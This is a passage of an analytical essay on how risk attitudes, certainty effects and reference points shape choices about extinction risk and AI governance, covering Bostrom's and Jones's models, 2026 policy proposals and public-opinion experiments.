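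A reader of *Longtermism risk and extinction* favored a fuller description that includes regret. If the birdwatcher gambles and sees nothing, she will know she could have seen 49 new species. Suppose this regret is as bad as losing the pleasure of d birds. The gamble is then worth 50 − 0.5d, so expected utility theory also recommends the sure 49 if d is greater than 2.

Regret can't justify choosing extinction in the same way. The regrets of those who make the choice are trivial compared with a billion years of happiness or misery. If people are ordinarily cautious mostly to avoid regret, their caution gives us little reason to be cautious about humanity's whole future.

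Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger consequence of the theory. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that civilizations everywhere become utopias, worth +100 per planet, and a 30 percent chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100. With r(p) = p², survival on one planet is worth −2, so humanity chooses extinction. It could go extinct now, or wait to find out whether it can reach a second planet and stop a civilization from arising there. There is a 50 percent chance that it can.

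1. If humanity goes extinct now, the second planet still faces the original gamble, which is worth −2.
2. If humanity waits, there is a 15 percent chance that the second planet becomes a dystopia, a 50 percent chance that it has no civilization and a 35 percent chance that it becomes a utopia. This is worth −15.5.

The theory therefore recommends immediate extinction, even though waiting might spare the second planet a gamble that isn't worth taking by the theory's own standard. It does so because waiting cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a strong enough reason to abandon the theory, but it makes the theory a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to prevent dystopias.

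Another objection is that the theory describes ordinary caution poorly. A commenter on *Longtermism risk and extinction* predicted that most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia. Pettigrew agreed that they probably would, but pointed out that expected utility theory also gives advice that people find absurd, such as choosing a tiny increase in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives today. He also suggested that people might be rejecting the utilitarian measure of goodness rather than the theory of choice.

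Neither of them had data on what people would say. Pettigrew's argument shows that a preference for extinction can be coherent, given certain values, odds and attitudes to risk, but not that anyone has that preference. He claims that most people are risk-averse, but the work he cites is about ordinary gambles, such as a health version of the Allais paradox. People who are cautious about gains often gamble to avoid a sure loss, and most would probably see extinction as a loss rather than a safe middle option between utopia and dystopia.

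## In the AI debate, which option is the certain one?

Applied to AI, the idea that people hate uncertainty becomes a political forecast: the public will prefer a path with a certain outcome, even a bad one, to a risky path that might turn out better. Nobody seems to have defended this forecast in full, though people do make parts of the argument. For example, ScienceBlog describes a study that uses the certainty effect to explain why women's support for a company adopting AI fell further than men's when the benefits became uncertain. A complete argument would need three premises:

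1. People favor options whose outcomes are certain.
2. One path of AI governance has a certain outcome, and its rivals don't.
3. People bring the attitudes they show in experiments to questions of policy.

The first premise is too simple, because people usually take a sure gain but often gamble to escape a likely loss. It is more defensible to say that people favor certainty when they can tolerate the certain outcome. Even if surveys supported the third premise, we would still need to know which path is the certain one and whether people find its outcome tolerable.

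People in the AI debate disagree about which option means certain doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, because old age and disease will kill everyone now alive. Each side describes the other's option as certain doom and its own as a chance of escape. If people preferred certain doom to a gamble, Yudkowsky and Soares should expect the public to want superintelligence, and Bostrom should expect it to want a ban.

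### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Someone who plays Russian roulette starts out healthy and could decline to play. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live only several more months without a bypass operation. The surgery might kill the patient at once or could bring many years of better health. The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens to a person who refuses the gamble.

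The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and leaves out those of people who might exist later. Its simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average.
2. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
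3. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because superintelligence is assumed to add so many years to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Impatience also lowers the threshold. Under the paper's formulas, people who value each year of life 3 percent less than the one before should accept a risk of at most about 44 percent, even for a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

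Bostrom also considers launching later, after more safety research. If the risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year makes the launch 2 percentage points safer. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also reduces survival by about 2 points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points, while deaths during the wait reduce survival by about 1.25 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

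In many of the more elaborate models, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause for a few months or years to test it. Bostrom doesn't recommend this as a policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong.

### Is the patient really dying?

The average person in the calculation has 40 years to lose, far more than the heart patient. For a healthy 20-year-old, declining superintelligence looks more like declining to play Russian roulette. Declining doesn't guarantee the worst outcome, because an immediate launch could kill people decades before anything else would.

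Age matters most when the gain in lifespan is modest. If superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life, a person with five years left gains on average at any risk below 80 percent, while a person with 60 years left gains only below 25 percent. Bostrom agrees that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. But everyone would have to undergo the launch together, unlike surgery, which can be done on one patient and not another.

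People who forgo superintelligence aren't certain to die early either, since medicine may find other ways to slow aging. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. One reader of his post on the forum LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusions dramatically. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that technical progress has been slow so far.

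The surgery comparison also leaves out that humanity outlives its members. When people die of old age, their children and grandchildren carry on, but a failed launch would kill everyone.

### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom counting only people alive today. He finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Several LessWrong readers made the same complaint. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied to the readers that he doesn't consider this person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that each part's implications are worth working out.

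Another reader changed the model to see how much this assumption matters. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader supposed that people would give up 10 percent of that for future generations, leaving 1,008 years. They would then wait 11 years instead of eight months, which by the model's formula would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

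So a little concern for future generations makes the best plan much more cautious. But the 10 percent sacrifice would fall unequally. At the model's death rate, nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die during the 11 years, compared with less than 2 percent during the eight months. The survivors would give up very little and have a better chance of a very long life.

Häggström also objects that the analysis is mostly about people's well-being rather than what they want. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit added that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world that doesn't end.

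The model does allow for some reluctance to gamble. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and some of his calculations value each extra year less than the one before. But he treats a slow decline as typical. If we leave out impatience, a person with those preferences would take the gamble once the chance of success passed about 60 percent. Many people would surely refuse to run a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double the years they have left.

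But the person-affecting view is closer to how the public thinks than these critics suggest. Most people in Schubert and colleagues' surveys seemed to give future generations little weight unless something reminded them to.

Consent is a separate problem. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes the paper for not mentioning consent. Kulveit criticized the surgery comparison on related grounds, because patients decide for themselves, whereas the paper seems to leave the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that we can analyze the risks and benefits of an operation without deciding for the patient, and that the same is true of AI. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what to do if some people refuse to consent.

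A LessWrong reader raised a different problem, that death may not be the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The gamble could then end worse than the certain death it is supposed to avert, and Bostrom's basic calculation omits this possibility.

### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Economists usually assume that people benefit less from each extra dollar as they grow richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how strongly this affects the risk worth taking. In the paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, a figure Jones admits is made up. Society chooses how many years to use the AI.

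γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility whether they are rich or poor. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the last, and consumption can raise utility only up to a limit.

1. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, or roughly $250,000 compared with yearly consumption of about $40,000.
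2. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. It is worth having as long as 0.01 × v is less than 0.10, which means until v reaches 10.
3. If γ is 1, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 only when people consume about 55 times as much as today. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent.
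4. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people consume 1.57 times as much as today. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.
5. If γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't use AI at all, because the limit on v is then 5 and v is already 6.

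In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once and must either accept it or give up AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction society should accept for different benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth, because utility is already close to its upper limit. The utility from longer lives has no such limit in the model. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. This helps explain Bostrom's high thresholds, since the main benefit in his calculation is also extra years of life.

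Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, because society has more to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that society must either use AI now or give it up forever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower, and a delay of a few decades would make very little difference to distant generations.

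In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's basic calculation, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each individual's risk is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify accepting less risk. A LessWrong reader used the equivalence against Bostrom, arguing that if a 97 percent risk of extinction is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, killing 97 percent of people to give the rest those years should be just as good. On this argument, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the killing, since the survivors could have children.

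Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same.

In Jones's model, people who turn down AI keep an ordinary life and grow 2 percent richer every year. The certain option is therefore tolerable, and refusing AI resembles buying insurance. Bostrom compares people who turn down AI to dying patients. Which outcome we call the baseline doesn't affect either calculation, because only final outcomes matter in expected utility theory, but it often affects people's actual choices.

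### Three proposals of 2026

We know very few of the odds in this debate. We can estimate from life tables roughly how many people will die of ordinary causes each year, but we have no comparable data for superintelligence. In economists' terms, ordinary death is a risk, while an AI catastrophe is ambiguous. The table applies this distinction to three real proposals.

| Proposal | Certain | Risky | Ambiguous |
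|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on superintelligence | Companies in the country can't legally build it | Ordinary deaths while the ban lasts | Whether others build it, and how long the ban lasts |
| Agreed limits on capability | Labs that comply must stop at each limit until they can show that they have adequate safeguards | Ordinary deaths during any delay | Whether labs comply, and whether the limits track danger |
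| Continued development under voluntary testing | Labs may keep developing more capable AI | Ordinary deaths until AI improves medicine, if it does | Whether AI causes a catastrophe, and whether tests would give warning |

#### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). It hasn't become law.

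Lawmakers can be certain of what a ban prohibits but not of its results, even though it looks like the certain option because it is the only one of the three that forbids the gamble. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less cooperative countries or to secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it.

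One LessWrong reader objected that several of these only describe a pause that fails, and that even a failed pause may be no riskier than speeding up. That may be so, but voting for a ban doesn't guarantee that it will work, so people who vote for one are also choosing a gamble, though it may well be a better one than the alternatives.

Supporters of a ban don't necessarily want to give up the benefits of superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy and says the real choice is between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. If he is right, a successful ban would delay the benefits, not rule them out, though people who died during the delay would never receive them.

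#### Agreed limits

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would rise over time, but labs could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

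This proposal leaves the outcome open, because what happens next depends on the evidence at each limit. Bostrom finds that such a policy can do better than a delay of fixed length, since it allows a quick launch if tests go well and a long wait if they don't. But in his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, so the public would know that a lab had passed a limit but not how much danger remained.

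#### Voluntary testing

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice, because the government has also used export controls to make a company withdraw models. So it is uncertain even how voluntary the system is.

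Under this approach, labs keep developing more capable AI unless someone intervenes. The outcome is no more certain than that of a ban, because continuing a familiar policy can still lead to a situation without precedent. People may still see it as the cautious choice because it requires no dramatic change of policy.

### How the reference point reverses the prediction

Bostrom's more modest example shows how the same ban can look like a safe baseline or a sure loss. Suppose a successful ban gives people 40 more years of life. Building superintelligence has a 1/3 chance of killing them immediately and a 2/3 chance of giving them 60 more years, which also averages 40 years.

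Someone who counts from the 40 years they expect now sees the ban as no change. Building superintelligence could gain them 20 years or lose them 40. Someone who already counts on 60 years sees the ban as a certain loss of 20. For that person, building it has a 1/3 chance of losing all 60 years and a 2/3 chance of losing nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, applied to years instead of dollars, give these values:

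| Years counted from | Ban | Build | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 years people expect now | 0 | −13.0 | Ban |
| The 60 years that superintelligence might bring | −31.4 | −28.9 | Build |

Both people face the same outcomes with the same odds. The first prefers the ban by a wide margin, because to them the possible loss of 40 years far outweighs the possible gain of 20. The second narrowly prefers to gamble, because the ban makes the loss certain.

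These figures illustrate how the prediction can reverse, but they don't measure how strongly real people would react. The formulas come from choices about modest sums of money, and they give implausible predictions when the prize is very large. If a successful launch gave people 1,400 years instead of 60, the formulas predict that they would accept even a 95 percent risk of immediate death, whichever reference point they used. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk is much more plausible.

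A third possible reference point is extinction, which someone may adopt if they are convinced that the race to superintelligence will kill everyone. For them, racing means certain doom, and a ban is a gamble that offers some chance of escape. If the ban fails, they are no worse off than if it had never been tried, unless enforcing it does some harm of its own. They therefore have good reason to support a ban even if it will probably fail, whether or not they prefer certainty.

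Citizens and their leaders may also start from different reference points. A commenter on *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* suggests that people who worry about AI may think their leaders can either gamble on AI and perhaps win lasting power, or refuse and definitely lose, whether to China, to populist reform or to gradual decline. If leaders do see stopping as a sure loss, prospect theory predicts that they will gamble. Citizens who mainly want to keep the life they have may see stopping as safe. That would fit the wariness of unchecked superhuman AI that the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Want Regulation or Prohibition of Superhuman AI* reports. The two groups could disagree about a ban even if they had the same attitude to risk and the same estimate of the danger.

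Reference points can also shift over time. A patient who takes a drug that AI discovered might see a halt to AI research as the loss of the next drug, while a neighbor who lost his job to AI might see it as a chance to recover what he had. Likewise, an agreed limit is a loss to an engineer who expected unrestricted progress but a gain to someone who expected no safeguards.

All three proposals have unknown odds, so we can't use that to predict which one people will see as certain. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey experiment, found that people who consider AI unpredictable have a stronger preference for safety-first regulation, but people can want safety without believing that any policy guarantees it.

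If people see every option as dangerous, they may judge the options quite differently. In Perfors and Van Dam's experiments, people leaned towards a completely safe option when there was one, but otherwise mostly chose the larger gain. Opponents of a ban might therefore weaken support for it by persuading people that it isn't completely safe, even without showing that it is as dangerous as continuing development.

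## Do citizens prefer policies with certain outcomes, including on AI?

Most people prefer a public reform with a certain result to a risky one that would do equally well on average, at least for schools or the police. Their preferences on AI are less clear, because researchers have mostly asked about goals, such as safety, and not about how certain each policy's results would be.

### Incumbents and challengers

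Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, applied prospect theory to politics by asking people to choose between candidates and between positions on referendum issues. As with money, people were risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, and losses affected them more than gains.

According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous notes by graduate students, the participants were undergraduates at Stanford and Berkeley and all the questions were hypothetical. In one type of question, students chose between an incumbent who would continue the present economic policies and a challenger with new ones. Some economists expected the new policies to bring growth, and others expected decline. Students favored the incumbent if their country was doing better than comparable countries, but not if it was doing worse.

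A change of reference point can explain this. Suppose the incumbent would leave everyone's income unchanged, while the challenger has an even chance of raising or lowering it by $1,000.

1. Voters who are content with their present income see the incumbent as no change. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, the $1,000 they might lose counts about 2.4 times as much as the $1,000 they might gain, so they keep the incumbent.
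2. Voters who compare themselves with a neighboring country, where incomes are $1,000 higher, see the incumbent as a sure loss of $1,000. The challenger offers them an even chance of losing $2,000 or nothing, which the formulas make about 16 percent less bad. They vote for the challenger.

The discontented voters face an equal-average choice. The contented voters' choice doesn't fit any of the three forms, because their sure option involves no loss and their gamble involves no catastrophe. In the students' version, the odds were also unclear because the economists disagreed.

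Quattrone and Tversky point out that their results fit the advantage that incumbents have in normal times and that challengers may have in bad times. But voters might also turn against an incumbent in bad times because they blame the incumbent, so we can't tell from election results how much of the swing comes from a willingness to gamble.

According to the notes, people also respond to ratios, so an unemployment rate of 10 percent seems twice as bad as one of 5 percent, while employment rates of 90 and 95 percent seem nearly the same. A rule might therefore win more support when described as cutting the chance of an AI disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent than when described as raising the chance of safety from 98 percent to 99 percent.

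### School mergers and police reforms

Baekgaard (2017), in *Prospect theory and public service outcomes*, used school mergers in Denmark to test whether citizens want certainty from public policy. Most Danes had probably heard arguments about merging schools, because the number of public schools fell by a quarter between 2007 and 2015, from 1,604 to 1,197. In a 2014 online survey, 1,395 Danes imagined that their municipality was considering two plans to replace some schools with larger ones.

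In one version, both plans cut school spending by 10 percent. Under the certain plan, the share of pupils passing their final exam would fall from 90 to 88 percent. Under the risky plan, it would have a 1/3 chance of falling to 84 percent and a 2/3 chance of staying at 90. The average fall is 2 percentage points under both plans. Other versions varied whether spending and pass rates went up or down, and which of the two was uncertain.

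Across all versions, 58.9 percent of the Danes chose the certain plan. Baekgaard then ran two similar experiments with 1,680 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose the certain option in 64.9 percent of the choices about schools and 68.1 percent of those about reorganizing a local police force.

#### More gambling over gains than over losses

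The Danes in Baekgaard's study were less willing to gamble when a reform involved losses. The risky plan attracted 46.1 percent of them when both spending and pass rates would improve, but 38.6 percent when one of the two would get worse. Baekgaard had expected losses to make people gamble more, as prospect theory predicts.

However, the Danish comparison mixes gambles over losses with gambles over gains. In half of the versions where something got worse, the uncertain part was the improvement. For example, some people knew that the pass rate would fall to 88 percent and had to choose between certain and uncertain savings. Baekgaard counts them as facing losses, although they were gambling over a gain.

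The American experiments are clearer because the uncertain result was either good or bad. In the schools experiment, the pass rate rose to 92 percent under both plans and only spending was uncertain. One plan was certain to change spending by 10 percent, while the other had a 1/3 chance of changing it by 30 percent. In the police experiment, the number of burglars arrested changed in the same way. Again, more people gambled when the possible change was an improvement, meaning lower spending or more arrests, than when it was for the worse.

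At the end of the survey, the same Americans answered the disease problem and showed the usual framing effect. When they read about deaths, 57.8 percent chose the gamble, compared with 19.7 percent when they read about lives saved. Their choices therefore fit prospect theory on an epidemic but contradicted it on schools and policing.

The odds may explain part of the difference. The worst outcome has a 2/3 chance in the disease problem but only a 1/3 chance in the reforms. Under the 1992 formulas, the gamble is about 20 percent less bad than the sure loss in the disease problem but only about 8 percent less bad in the reforms, so people had less reason to gamble with the reforms. The odds can't explain the whole result, because the formulas still predict more gambling over losses than over gains.

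#### Why people wanted certainty

Baekgaard asked the Americans to explain their choices about the police. Most answers, such as remarks about not being a gambler, were uninformative, but a few were more useful. One person thought that "Government should not be making policy based on chance." Another, who could choose a policy that might lead to more arrests, reasoned that if it failed, nothing would change and nobody would be harmed.

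That second person seems to have treated the present level of policing as the minimum acceptable level. A gamble on more arrests can't take arrests below that level, but a gamble on fewer arrests could cut them by 30 percent. The certain reform that reduces arrests would cut them by only 10 percent, so people who mainly want to avoid the worst result would accept the certain loss.

Baekgaard also suggests that people may be more careful with things they can't replace. France Leclerc and colleagues had earlier found that people were more risk-averse when they stood to lose time than when they stood to gain it. A family can make up for money lost on one bet by winning another, but the savings from a school merger can't undo a child's failed exam.

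Half of the Americans saw changes of 3 and 9 percent instead of 10 and 30. In the schools experiment, those who saw the smaller changes gambled more, which suggests that people grow more cautious about public services as more is at stake. The difference in the police experiment was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Placing the reform in the participant's own town had no overall effect.

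Participants in these experiments could not choose to keep the current policy, so those who disliked both reforms may have picked the certain one because it was closer to what they already had. Some may also have welcomed higher school spending, which Baekgaard treats as a loss. Even so, the Americans' choices are the best evidence that citizens will accept a certain policy setback over an equally bad gamble. The setbacks were modest and survivable, such as a 10 percent drop in arrests.

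Preferences about policies that involve deaths seem to follow the older pattern. *The Effect of Gain-versus-Loss Framing of Economic and Health Prospects*, by Hameleers and Boukes, presented Dutch citizens with different ways of dealing with the virus during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wording that stressed gains made people favor the safe measures, while wording that stressed losses made them more willing to support the risky ones. Which pattern would apply to AI is hard to say, since an AI policy can affect jobs and public services as well as the chance of mass death.

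### Do politicians prefer certainty more than voters do?

Citizens' preferences only become policy if politicians act on them, and politicians have their own attitudes to risk. The political scientist Loewen and a colleague gave 440 serving local politicians across the United States a modified version of the disease problem, which originally offers options with the same average outcome. The wording changed how willing the politicians were to gamble, as it does with other people. Reminding them that they answer to voters made some take more risks.

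This complicates the idea that officials seek certainty because they fear blame, since the same fear may lead them to gamble to avoid a sure loss. If fear of blame led these politicians to gamble, accountability to voters wouldn't necessarily make governments more careful with AI.

Politicians don't always follow prospect theory either. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us* (2017) describes an experiment by Jona Linde and Barbara Vis with Dutch members of parliament. Baekgaard reports that the members were no more willing to gamble over losses than over gains, whether the outcome was votes or the economy. Nicholson-Crotty, Nicholson-Crotty and Webeck studied unelected officials in *Are public managers more risk averse*. They found that public managers were no more risk-averse or attached to the status quo than managers in private companies, and possibly less so under some conditions.

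So there is little reason to assume that politicians or officials want certainty more than other people do. But these studies all concern ordinary public decisions or a standard disease problem, and an official deciding whether to allow a technology that might kill everyone would have no comparable experience.

### Safety against innovation

The largest of the experiments on AI policy asked what regulation should achieve. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

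- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (about 56 versus 44 percent). A proposal's purpose affected their choices roughly four times as much as who wrote the rules or at what level they applied.

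The 12-point gap understates how strongly people preferred safety when choosing directly between safety and innovation. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose couldn't affect the choice. If all of the gap comes from the other 57 percent, people chose safety in roughly 60 percent of those pairs and innovation in 40 percent, a gap of about 21 points. People also rated the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale, so preferring safety didn't mean opposing rules that promote innovation.

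The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. The result in China was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The preference was about as strong in all three areas of use, although the harms ranged from losing a job to losing human control over weapons.

#### What unpredictability does and doesn't explain

Before they saw any proposals, participants rated how predictable the consequences of AI are for human society. Those who found them unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety. At first sight this supports the claim that uncertainty drives people towards safe policies, but at least three kinds of people would answer in this way:

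- Someone who is averse to ambiguity dislikes AI because nobody knows the odds.
- Someone who fears a small chance of catastrophe wants to reduce it, and would want the same if experts agreed on the exact odds.
- Someone who expects AI to do harm may call it unpredictable simply because they don't trust it.

We can't use the survey to tell these people apart, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured how unpredictable people found AI but didn't vary this experimentally. People who saw AI as a risk to society, or expected it to affect them personally, also preferred safety more strongly, so the answers about unpredictability may partly reflect general worry.

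The proposals don't match any of the three forms of choice. They included no odds or outcomes, and a rule meant to strengthen safety might fail. Participants who chose safety may have imagined something like a small-chance choice, in which society gives up some innovation to make a disaster less likely.

A poll about pausing or banning advanced AI has the same problem, because people who see a ban as the safe choice and people who see it as a last chance to avoid catastrophe would both count as supporters. To tell them apart, a pollster would also have to ask what they expect to happen with and without a ban.

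#### Do elites want something different?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. These elite respondents also preferred safety, but less strongly, and they had a stronger preference for governments rather than technology firms writing the rules.

This fits the suggestion that leaders and citizens start from different reference points. People with well-paid professional jobs might already count on the gains they expect from AI, so strict rules look like a loss to them. Another possible explanation is that they feel better protected if something goes wrong. The comparison was exploratory and involved well-paid professionals rather than heads of government, so it is only weak evidence of how leaders would choose.

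### When AI is certain to create jobs

A study of why women are more skeptical of AI than men comes closer to testing the certainty effect, because the researchers varied the odds. Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three colleagues published it in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026 as *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*. The data come from an opt-in panel run by the pollster YouGov in November 2023, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, so the answers predate most of the AI systems people use today.

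The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* describes a study in which 3,049 participants from the United States and Canada rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both slightly below the midpoint, so on average neither group leaned towards agreeing.

Participants also chose between $1,000 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $2,000, which have the same average gain. More women than men took the sure money. Men and women who chose the gamble saw AI as about equally risky, and the two groups differed clearly only among people who took the sure money.

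In the experiment, people read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that the AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100 percent down to 30 percent, and asked how strongly people supported adopting it. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women and men gave similar support. When the chance was 30 percent, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's averaged 2.98.

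Magistro told Northeastern Global News, in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), that the gender gap in skepticism of AI "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty." The experiment does show that the stated odds matter, especially to women. But lowering the chance of success also lowers AI's expected benefit, so the result may not reflect aversion to uncertainty alone.

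Suppose the company will add 100 jobs if things go well and cut 100 if they go badly. If success is certain, it adds 100 jobs, but if the chance of success is 30 percent, it loses 40 on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100). Someone indifferent to uncertainty should support AI in the first case and oppose it in the second. Women may also react more strongly because they have more to lose. Among people without a university degree, women were more likely than men to work in jobs exposed to disruption, and the researchers consider this exposure one cause of the gender gap.

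Comparing support across several equal drops in probability would separate the certainty effect from a simple dislike of bad odds. In the same example, going from 100 to 90 percent and going from 60 to 50 percent each lower the average outcome by 20 jobs, so people who care only about the average should react equally to both. Under the 1992 formulas, the weight of the good outcome falls by about 0.29 between 100 and 90 percent but by only about 0.05 between 60 and 50 percent. A much sharper drop in support for AI just below 100 percent would therefore be good evidence of a certainty effect. We can't tell whether support dropped this way from the difference between men and women at 100 percent and at 30 percent.

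ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* also reports that women's support for government regulation rose as the odds for jobs got worse, while men's hardly changed. If people wanted regulation mainly because they dislike uncertainty, we would expect men's support to rise at least somewhat too, since plenty of men take the sure $1,000. Men's views on regulation may depend more on what they think of government in general.

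The open answers also suggest uncertainty about AI's benefits. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what those benefits are. A person who can't name a benefit has little reason to accept a risk, whatever their attitude to gambles. Evidence of real benefits might change such people's minds more than promises that nothing will go wrong.

The choice about the company doesn't match any of the three forms. It has no sure loss, because a company that doesn't adopt AI presumably carries on as before. At 100 percent, AI is the certain option, and people support it because the certain result is good. At 30 percent, AI is a gamble that will probably eliminate jobs, and turning it down is the tolerable alternative. This is a little like a small-chance choice, except that the disaster is much more likely and much smaller.

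### A race that rewards unsafe choices

Surveys ask citizens what they want from AI, but companies and governments also have to choose while their rivals are choosing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple version of this race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

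Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a player who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk.

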